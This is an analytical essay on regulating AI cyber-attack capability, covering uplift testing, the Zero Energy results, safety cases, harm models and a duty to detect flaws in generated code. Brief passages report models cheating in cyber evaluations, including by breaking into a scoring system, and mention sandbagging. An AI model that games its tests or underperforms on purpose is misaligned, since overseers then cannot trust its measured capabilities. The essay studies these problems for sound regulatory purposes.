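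AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

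A result of 12 successes in 12 runs is much firmer than 3 in 10, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 100%. But that interval covers only chance variation between runs against this one network, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would succeed against twelve different companies.

AISI gave several other reasons for caution. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for or responding to intruders. One of Windows' defences for login secrets was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security patches. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

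A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but gives weaker evidence that they can get inside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

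The models had no internet access and no human help, which made the task harder than it would be for a real attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

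### Autonomous success and uplift

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a rough idea of $p_1$, the success rate with the system, for an attacker who can get the model without its safeguards and only has to start it. They don't measure $p_0$, the success rate without the system. If a free model also solved Zero Energy every time, the uplift in success rate would be zero.

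The simplest remedy is to run the baseline tools on the same range under the same conditions. For example, Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, the Chinese model that AISI tested in July, completed it in 1 of 10. Kimi K3 would belong on the list of baseline tools once people could download it. If both tests used the same budget and scaffold, the estimated uplift of Mythos Preview over Kimi K3 would be 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 75.

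Even a gap that large would not quite prove a breach of a ten-point limit, because the interval includes values below ten. With 100 runs per model and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between about 38 and 60 points, all of it above the limit. Even at $85 per run, AISI's estimate for a long attempt with a closed model, all 200 runs would cost $17,000, far less than a trial with hundreds of people.

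GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, which suggests that weaker free models would probably fail too. If so, the uplift from an unprotected Astra model could be close to 100 points for this task. But GPT-5.6 Sol is not free, and some free model could be better at this kind of attack, so a regulator should run the comparison instead of inferring the result.

Testing two models without a person can misstate how much more the stronger one would help an attacker. A skilled person could steer either model past an obstacle, and if that help raised the weaker model's success rate more, the autonomous tests would exaggerate the uplift. They would understate it if the person knew how to use the stronger model's output but gained nothing from the weaker one's. Autonomous tests can show which systems and tasks need a human trial, and how much of the attack the person would still have to do.

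### Budgets, scaffolds and elicitation

A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers let it use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its ranges rose "log-linearly" with the computing used during an attempt, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount of progress. If a model completes 8 steps with 1 million tokens and 14 steps with 10 million, it should complete about 20 with 100 million. AISI did not see the gains stop at any point.

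A low token limit can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for a set of shorter cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. It would presumably have scored zero with the smaller limit.

The budget should come from the description of the attacker in the rule's schedule. With $10,000 to spend, an attacker could afford about 59 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

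$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. This calculation suits an attacker who can retry without consequences. Against a defended network, a failed attempt may alert someone, which would make later attempts less likely to work.

The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. On ExploitBench, only one model besides Mythos Preview reached the top tier, and it did so on just 2 of the 41 flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, built around a very small model, that found all 9 planted weaknesses in a program. Without the handcrafted parts, the model found none or 2, depending on the scoring.

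Evaluators have to choose between giving every model the same scaffold and giving each model the one that suits it best. ExploitBench uses an identical scaffold, which makes the scores easy to compare, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. ExploitGym uses the scaffold that each developer recommends. An uplift test should follow ExploitGym's approach for both the system and the baseline tools, because attackers will use whatever works.

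Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, which includes choosing the scaffold, wording the instructions well and preventing the model from giving up early. One version of ExploitBench sends messages encouraging a model to continue if it stops with much of its budget left. Uplift looks too small if testers elicit the regulated system poorly, and too large if they elicit the baseline poorly. Developers therefore have an incentive to work harder on the baseline, and critics on the regulated system, so the rule should require equal effort on both and a record of what the testers tried.

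Testers also have to read the record of what the model did. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can carry out the attack. But if it broke into the scoring system to get the answer, the run may reveal more about its hacking ability than the intended task would have. Testers should report such runs separately instead of deleting them.

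Changes left over from earlier runs can also distort scores. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Testers should restore the whole network to its original state before each attempt.

### When a test becomes too easy or too hard

A task can measure uplift only if some attackers succeed and others fail. RAND learned little about uplift from its harder chains because nearly everyone in both groups failed them. A few months later, an agent solved all of them, so they were useful for measuring uplift only briefly, if at all.

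The same thing has happened to other tests. Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had reached ExploitBench's top tier on 21 of 41 flaws. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did.

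Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. A saturated test can still show that a free tool has fallen behind, but not which of two leading systems is more capable. Time and cost remain useful for comparing leading systems for a while. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one did so at less than half the cost. A regulator should also keep harder tasks in reserve.

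Harder tests will probably need defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend networks where someone can detect and respond to attacks, but acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on how good the defenders are. This is a problem for a legal standard, since a developer could pass because the defenders performed unusually well. One option is to use the same automated defender for every run, then repeat a smaller number of runs against human defenders to check whether the results are realistic.

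### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

A developer with a weak model may be able to show that it needs no large trial. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Developers of nuclear plants and aircraft already write them. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help even without safeguards.

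The developer first describes the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. A model that can't enable the easiest attacks probably can't enable harder ones.

Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, and explains why they are good substitutes. It tests the model on these tasks with the model working alone, with a human overseer, or in a trial with people. The results have to show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill. The developer also has to show that it ran the tests well.

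At each step, the developer writes down its assumptions and anything that would undermine the argument, which Goemans and colleagues call a "defeater". An example is a new scaffold that doubles the model's score. They also acknowledge that nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer has to monitor for them after release and revise the case if they appear.

Unrealistically easy tests are useful because a model that fails them is unlikely to do better against a real security team. Zero Energy had no human defenders and gave the models a head start, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more reassuring than it would be in a realistic test. The same conditions make the Astra models' success less alarming.

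But failures show inability only if there are enough of them. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need about 72 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $12,000, or more if unsuccessful runs used a larger budget. The argument also fails if a model performs below its ability during testing, a behaviour known as sandbagging. In 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting it.

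An inability case can fail before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A developer that cannot rule out a capability has to argue instead that its safeguards keep attackers from using it. That requires a different test, in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards.

### A minimum test report

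A regulator can't interpret a success rate without knowing how the testers obtained it. The clause could therefore require a standard report:

> For each scheduled attack task, the developer shall report:
>
> - the success rate with the baseline tools under the same conditions, and which tools the testers used;
> - the number of attempts allowed, and the time, tokens and money allowed and used for each;
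> - the scaffold and the steps taken to get the best performance from the system and the baseline tools;
> - the results with safeguards on and off;
> - the number of runs planned, completed and interrupted, and the outcome of each;
> - a 95% interval for each success rate and for the difference between them.

The published results for Zero Energy would meet part of this requirement.

| Item | What is known about Zero Energy |
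|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, but it is not a freely available tool |
| Budget | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Scaffold | The models worked without human help; AISI thinks a better scaffold could improve the results |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Runs | 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra; 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, plus one interrupted |
| 95% interval, calculated from the runs | 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra; 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra |

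AISI did not include a baseline and did not need one to measure capability. If a developer were trying to show that it complies with an uplift limit, the lack of a baseline would be a serious gap in its evidence.

The developer should decide how to treat interrupted runs before testing begins. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run counted as a failure, its result would be 11 out of 12, and the lower end of the interval would fall from 72% to about 62%. The developer should also fix the number of runs in advance, or at least a rule for stopping once the estimate is precise enough. Otherwise the developer could stop testing as soon as the results looked good.

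Testing a product with its safeguards off measures the uplift attackers could get by bypassing them, which can be much larger than the uplift from the product as released. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with the baseline tools, 15% with the released product and 90% with the same product with its safeguards disabled. The released product meets a ten-point limit because its uplift is 5 points. But a new bypass that removed all the safeguards would raise the uplift to 80 points, so the regulator would have good reason to test those safeguards more often.

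## Deciding how much uplift is material

The uplift clause lets a system raise attackers' success rate by up to X percentage points, and someone has to choose X. A trial can estimate how much a system raises the success rate, but how much is tolerable depends on how many people would attack, how often, and how much harm each successful attack would do.

### Why a test score is not yet a risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the yearly damage from a type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Most tests of AI systems give a regulator information only about the chance of success.

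Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, which gives 100 successful attacks a year. A new AI system attracts 50 more attackers, lets each attacker make 20 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 15%. Successful attacks rise to 150 × 20 × 0.15 = 450 a year. The system would pass a standard that limits the increase in success rate to ten points, because the rate rose by only five, even though successful attacks more than quadrupled.

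A high score can also mean little extra harm. If a ransomware gang already breaks into more companies than its staff can negotiate with, a model that writes better exploits helps it little. Jackson and colleagues add that whether a capability is manageable or intolerable can depend on the defences in a given setting.

### A capability level

One way to set a limit is to name a task and act when a system can do it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold that outside testers could check. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done so. The researchers argue that a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%.

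The requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval be above zero is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. But the lower end of the chosen Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single success is still enough. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of reaching the level in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would work better, because a model would then need at least three successes in ten attempts.

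Jackson and colleagues object to fixed cut-offs in general because a yes-or-no line leaves out how likely each outcome is, which makes risk harder to quantify and thresholds harder to update. But a legal limit has to draw a line somewhere. The bigger problem with using a capability level to limit uplift is that it ignores what attackers can already do without the model. Kimi K3 has already completed The Last Ones once, so if attackers can download it, this level would also cover closed models that give them no additional help.

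### A relative increase

A limit can instead cap how much a system multiplies attackers' success, speed or number of attempts. Murray and colleagues define two such ratios:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{P^{\text{AI}}_{\text{success}}}{P^{\text{base}}_{\text{success}}}$$

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N^{\text{AI}}_{\text{attempts}} \times N^{\text{AI}}_{\text{actors}}}{N^{\text{base}}_{\text{attempts}} \times N^{\text{base}}_{\text{actors}}}$$

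Here $N_{\text{attempts}}$ is the number of attempts per attacker per year. In the example above, efficacy uplift is 15/10 = 1.5 and volume uplift is (20 × 150)/(10 × 100) = 3. Multiplying them gives a 4.5-fold increase in successful attacks.

A few companies have set numbers for speed or cost. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-day vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure.

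Faster work leads to more attacks only if time is what limits attackers. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed most. The reasons included the risk of attracting police attention and a shortage of infrastructure from which to launch attacks.

A trial can capture the effect of speed if each participant gets several equivalent targets and the testers count how many the participant breaks into in the allotted hours. It can't show how many new people would take up hacking because of the system. Ratios also don't show the size of the problem, since an increase from five attacks a year to ten and an increase from five million to ten million are both a factor of two.

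### A limit on expected harm

An expected-harm limit puts every type of attack on the same scale, usually dollars a year. For attack type $j$, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the success probability and the harm per success, then subtract the result without AI from the result with it:

$$\Delta E[H_j] = N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}$$

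For their own cyber estimates, they use a shorter formula:

$$\text{added harm}_j = q_j \times N_j^{0} \times P_j^{\text{AI}} \times h_j$$

The quantity $q$ is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of the baseline number, not the share of existing attempts in which attackers use AI. $P^{\text{AI}}$ is the success rate of the extra attempts alone.

Take their figures for ransomware against large companies, with a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million of harm per success:

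$$0.10 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4\text{ million} = \$12\text{ billion}$$

That means 5,000 extra attempts and 3,000 extra successes a year. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The calculation therefore assumes that criminals using the model would succeed against real companies as often as the model succeeded against a simulated network with no active defenders.

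Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, from first access to final damage:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.084$$

They acknowledge that the two estimates of the same quantity differ sevenfold and do not resolve the difference. The table shows how much the $12 billion figure changes when a single assumption is changed.

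| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Published figures | $12 billion |
| Success rate of 8.4%, from the stages | $1.7 billion |
| Success rate of 30%, from an earlier AISI test of the same model | $6 billion |
| 50% more attempts instead of 10% | $60 billion |
| Existing attackers also improve, from 50% to 60% | $32 billion |

The last row matters because the shorter formula leaves out existing attackers, who would presumably use the model too. The row above it matters because AI agents could launch attacks without more people becoming criminals. Anterola and colleagues say this could make their volume estimates too low.

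The estimated added harm from public access to the model is $67.9 billion a year across ten types of attack. But $49.9 billion would remain if the model had never completed the test The Last Ones, because most of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, whose success rates don't depend on that test. Whether a model exceeded a limit on total harm would therefore depend little on the main test behind the estimate.

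Anterola and colleagues then adjust for who can use the model. They guess that publishing the parameters would double the harm, while limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. To keep the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They take the $1 billion threshold from SB 53 but apply it to a year's total harm, whereas the law applies it to a single incident.

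### Where the estimates come from

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with figures on security spending. Anterola and colleagues use judgement to divide the $500 billion among their ten types of attack, so the figures for each type are not independent evidence. One of these figures implies 1.2 national-scale compromises a year costing $10 billion each, which seems high for events that would be difficult to hide.

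They rely most on the finding that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm even if the baseline is only $100 billion, in which case the added harm is $13.6 billion. But this check changes only the baseline and keeps their guesses about AI's effect. If there were one-fifteenth as many extra attempts, the added harm would fall below $1 billion.

Murray and colleagues relied on structured expert judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. They answered questions of the form "if a model can solve this benchmark task, how many attackers will there be?", for which nobody has direct data.

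For eight other scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

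They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect which. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model writes expert-quality phishing emails, and that people fall for 20% of expert emails and 5% of ordinary ones. The predicted success rate is then 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 15.5%. If a test confirms that the emails are expert quality, the prediction rises to 20%. The network can also be used to infer the model's skill from its results. If the first email succeeds, the chance that the model writes at expert level rises from 70% to about 90%.

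Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for setting AI thresholds because they can combine test results, incident records and opinions. An expert's estimate can count as a small set of data. For example, if an expert guesses that 20% of attempts succeed, and that guess is given the weight of ten observed attempts, then 30 successes in 100 real attempts would raise the estimate to 29%. A regulator can also vary each quantity to see which one affects the risk most and is therefore worth measuring next.

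The networks are hard to check because nobody has a record of intolerable AI-enabled attacks to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a network given earlier data would have predicted later incidents. They also warn that security companies, whose reports are a major source of baseline figures, may exaggerate threats to increase demand. A network doesn't remove these problems, but it makes disagreements more specific, because someone who finds $12 billion too high has to say which input is wrong.

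### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

A regulator can also work backwards from a tolerable amount of harm to a value for X. Let $a$ be the share of existing attempts in which attackers would try to use the system, and $B$ the most added harm the regulator will accept in a year. Then

$$X = 100 \times \frac{B}{a \times N \times h}$$

The share counts attackers who try to use the system, because the trial already measures how many of them the system's safeguards stop. The table applies the formula to three of Anterola and colleagues' attack types, with $B$ set to $1 billion and an assumed share of 5%.

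| Attack | Attempts a year | Harm per success | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 2.5 points |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | 10 points |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | $10 billion | 17 points |

A single ten-point limit would suit the ransomware but allow $4 billion a year of extra phishing losses.

The formula gives the loosest limit for the most destructive attacks, and few governments would accept that. A rise of 17 points in 5% of twelve attempts means about one extra $10 billion disaster every ten years. That averages $1 billion a year, but a country can absorb steady losses from fraud more easily than one enormous attack. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. For strong attackers, a limit should probably cap that chance instead of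 the average. It is also doubtful that only 5% of attempts by such a small group would involve the system. If all twelve did, X would fall from 17 points to 0.8.

Attackers' skill doesn't determine which group needs the stricter limit. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Vetting customers probably works better against weak attackers, since a state can set up a convincing company. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled group but only 91% of the exposure to the most skilled.

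Some limits would also be too small to test. If attackers used the system in every ransomware attempt on a large company, X would be half a percentage point. With a baseline success rate of 50%, a trial would need more than 120,000 people in each group to give even a system that added no uplift an 80% chance of passing. A regulator who wants a limit that strict has to control access to the system, because no realistic trial could show compliance.

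### Gross or net uplift

Gross uplift counts only the help AI gives attackers, while net uplift subtracts the help it gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimate gross harm but also test how much defence could reduce it. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the two least skilled groups, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If it cancelled all the added harm from those two groups, $18.25 billion would remain.

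The case for a net limit is that the public cares whether successful attacks become more common overall. A gross limit could ban a tool that prevents ten attacks for every one it enables. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found dozens of serious flaws in Firefox, which could help people who never use the model.

Supporters of a gross limit can reply that attackers may benefit first. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The benefits and losses also fall on different people. A bank may use AI to patch its systems within hours, while a small clinic with the same software waits months. Developers could also easily exaggerate the benefits, because a trial can count successful break-ins but an attack that never happened leaves little evidence.

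A net limit can also approve the wrong form of release. Suppose releasing a system to everyone would add $12 billion of harm a year and prevent $15 billion, while releasing it only to vetted defenders would add $1 billion and prevent $13 billion. Public release would pass a net limit because it prevents $3 billion more harm than it adds. Restricted release would be $9 billion better, but a rule that compares public release only with no release doesn't take that option into account.

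A standard should therefore limit gross uplift and treat defensive benefit as grounds for an exception. To get an exception, a developer would have to show that the benefit outweighs the added harm and that a more restricted release would not provide most of that benefit. This puts a heavy burden on open-weight developers, whose users include defenders that no vetting programme would reach. They could argue that these defenders would lose the benefit under a restricted release, and a regulator should consider evidence of this.

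### What observed misuse can calibrate

Records of real attacks could replace some of the guesses. AI companies publish threat reports about misuse they have detected, and Jackson and colleagues summarise several. In the 2025 extortion of 17 organisations, an AI agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, collected passwords and wrote customised ransom notes. Other reports describe people with no expertise in cryptography selling ransomware.

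Such reports help a regulator choose attack tasks and describe realistic attackers. They are much less useful for estimating success rates, because they rarely record how many attacks failed. The extortionist's 17 successes would be a rate of 17% if they tried 100 organisations, but 1.7% if they tried 1,000. The reports also cannot show how many organisations the same person would have breached without AI.

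Comparing reports over time can also mislead. In August 2023, Google's security business Mandiant described attackers' use of generative AI as limited. By January 2025, Google was reporting that state-backed groups used AI to research vulnerabilities, write phishing messages, move through networks and avoid detection. Much of that growth is probably real, but nobody can calculate its rate from these two reports, because the first surveyed attackers in general and the second covered only users of Google's own model, Gemini.

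Attributing an attack to AI is hard because the developer sees the attacker's requests but often not what happened to the target, and the victim sees only the break-in. Malware doesn't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote it, and an attacker can combine output from several models. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the requests. Developers also report only the misuse they catch, which may overrepresent careless attackers.

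Proof that an attacker used AI doesn't show that the attack depended on it. Investigators would also have to ask which stages the AI carried out and whether the attacker could have completed them with the baseline tools.

National crime statistics are too crude to reveal a breach of the limit. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, a small fraction of the estimated $500 billion worldwide. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of that estimate, which is uncertain by a factor of ten.

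Investigators could instead take a random sample of attacks, including failed ones, and compare victims' evidence with developers' logs. If they traced 40 of 1,000 ransomware attempts to a system, the share $a$ in the formula for X would be at least about 4%, and probably higher because some use would escape detection.

### A decision rule

These pieces fit together in a rule that gives X a value for each task and treats the most destructive attacks separately:

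> For each scheduled attack task, the regulator shall publish low, central and high estimates of the attempts per year, the share of attempts likely to involve the system, and the harm per success, and cite the source of each. Before testing begins, it shall set an uplift threshold, X, so that, on the central estimates, uplift of X would add at most B dollars a year of harm from existing attempts. It shall not deduct defensive benefits. Uplift is material if the testers are 95% confident that it is above X, and not material if they are 95% confident that it is below X. Otherwise the result is unresolved, and the developer shall not release the system in that form. For an attack that could cause more than H dollars of harm in one incident, the regulator shall require R runs with the system and R with the baseline tools, and uplift is material if the system completes the task significantly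 more often.

The earlier trial had an estimated uplift of 15 points, and the testers could be 95% confident that the true figure was above 6 and 95% confident that it was below 24. If the task were ransomware against a large company, the regulator might estimate that attackers would use the system in 5% of attempts, with a low estimate of 2% and a high estimate of 20%.

| Share of attempts | X | Result | Added harm a year at 15 points |
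|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 points | Not material | $0.6 billion |
| 5% | 10 points | Unresolved | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | 2.5 points | Material | $6 billion |

The official result is "unresolved", so the developer could not release the system in that form. The regulator should publish the whole table, because it shows that the decision depends on the share as much as on the trial. A larger trial would narrow the range of 6 to 24 points but provide no information about the share. Setting X before the trial prevents either side from choosing a convenient share once it knows the result.

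The rule does not cover attacks that people would attempt only because the system exists. Anterola and colleagues estimate that ransomware attacks of this kind alone cost $12 billion. No limit on success rates would prevent them. The regulator should estimate the harm from these attacks separately and, if it is large, restrict who can use the system.

The choice of B is political. As Jackson and colleagues point out, statistics cannot define an intolerable risk, and most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks never agreed to the exposure. A legislature could set B and H and leave the estimates to the regulator, which could then correct them without reopening the question of how much harm is acceptable.

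## Writing a duty to detect vulnerabilities in generated code

Unlike the uplift limit, a detection duty mostly concerns people who don't want to break into computers. For example, a shop owner might ask a coding tool for a customer login page and put it online without reading the code. If the page passes whatever visitors type straight to the database, a stranger can steal the customers' records.

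*When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) describes this practice, known as vibe coding, as accepting AI-written code without thorough review or manual testing. Kemper doubts that the market will correct it, because customers can't fully assess how secure a product is. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports research by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that defects per line have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. At that pace, total defects grow by about 22% a year, even if AI writes code as well as people do.

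A first attempt at the duty might read:

> An AI system that generates code shall detect vulnerabilities in that code.

If the duty says only "detect", a developer could comply by finding a flaw in a login page and telling nobody. The duty might require the developer to scan the code, warn the user, withhold or repair flawed code, or keep the amount of flawed output below a set limit.

### Scan, warn, repair or cap

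A duty to scan lets the developer choose the scanner, its settings and what to do with the results. A developer could meet the duty by switching off most of the scanner's rules, running it on all its code and filing the reports. Even an honest scan may not help. The NCSC warns that finding vulnerabilities can leave an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

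A duty to warn gets the information to someone who could act on it. But the developer still decides how sure the tool must be before it warns, and could attach "this code may contain security flaws" to every answer. A minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate would prevent that, but they can't make anyone heed the warning. The shop owner may not understand it, and professionals often ship flawed code anyway. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* reports that 75% of firms in a survey by Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding such flaws, admitted that they frequently or sometimes deploy code they know is vulnerable.

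If the tool must withhold or repair flawed code, the user's diligence matters less. The developer can choose whether the tool refuses the request, rewrites the code or removes the risky part. But the duty applies only to flaws the tool finds, so a developer whose tool detects fewer flaws has less work to do. A tool could also fix a flawed login page by removing the login. Kemper reports that tools asked to improve code often introduced errors or unwanted features. Newer tools are probably better at this, but any repair can add a new flaw.

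A ceiling limits how often the tool delivers flawed code. The developer can meet it with better training data, a scanner, a second model that reviews the first one's work, or a library of components that people have already checked. The ceiling counts every flaw that reaches the user, whether or not the tool detected it, so a developer can't use a poor detector as an excuse. This makes it the only one of the four duties that is fully an outcome standard.

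Developers can game a ceiling too, especially if it counts flaws per line. Suppose one tool completes a set of tasks in 10,000 lines with 10 flaws, and another takes 40,000 lines and leaves 20. The second tool has half as many flaws per line but gives its users twice as many. Padding of this kind may not even be deliberate, since Kemper notes that vibe-coded programs tend to be much longer than human-written ones. Counting per task solves this problem. A developer could still keep the count low by refusing difficult requests, so the clause also needs a minimum for useful work:

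> The system shall deliver working code for at least W% of the scheduled coding tasks, and vulnerable code for no more than F%.

### Which flaws count

A list is the simplest way to define "vulnerable". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software flaw, and its Top 25 ranks the most dangerous, including the database flaw in the login page. Two examiners with the same list should usually agree on whether a program contains a listed flaw. But a developer could train a model to avoid only those 25 types.

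A list based on past software may also miss mistakes typical of AI. Kemper describes slopsquatting, in which a model writes a program that relies on a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker publishes malware under the invented name. Models often repeat the names they invent, so attackers can guess which ones to register.

The alternative is to count every exploitable flaw. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of software and connected devices, defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". This definition covers unlisted flaws and excludes those no attacker can reach. It also gives developers a reason to limit the damage a flaw can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recommends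 strict rules on what a program can do even if someone compromises it.

A coding tool often doesn't know the conditions its code will run in. The same login page might end up on the public internet or on a laptop with no connection. Also, the best proof that a flaw is exploitable is a working exploit, and an uplift limit gives developers a reason to stop their tools from writing exploits.

A test can get around the first problem because the testers write the tasks. Each task can state where the program will run, what data it will hold and who can reach it. That also makes it easier to decide how serious a flaw must be to count. A numerical severity score would invite arguments over whether a flaw deserves a 6.9 or a 7.0, so the schedule could name consequences instead:

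> "Vulnerable code" means code with one or more flaws of a scheduled type that, under the conditions stated in the task, would let an attacker read or change protected data, take over an account, run a program or stop the service.

The words "one or more" matter because attackers can combine flaws that are minor on their own. The scheduled types could be the Top 25 plus known AI mistakes, such as references to packages that do not exist, and the regulator would update them. This leaves out exploitable flaws of unlisted types, but it lets two examiners test the same code and reach the same result.

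### Which code counts

Snippets, fragments of a few lines, are the easiest code to test, but a low rate of flawed snippets can still mean a high rate of flawed programs. Suppose 2% of snippets contain a flaw and a program consists of 50 of them. If the flaws occur independently, the chance that the program contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

To keep 95% of such programs free of flaws, the flaw rate for snippets would have to be about 0.1%. Some flaws also arise only when parts are combined, for instance when one part assumes another has already checked the password. The schedule should therefore include whole applications, with their own value of F.

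Agents that change existing programs need different treatment, because scanning only the code they write can miss vulnerabilities they create. Suppose an old program contains an unsafe function that only staff can use, and an agent adds a public web page that calls it. None of the new lines is faulty, but anyone on the internet can now exploit the old function. An agent can also create a vulnerability by deleting a security check, which leaves no new code to scan.

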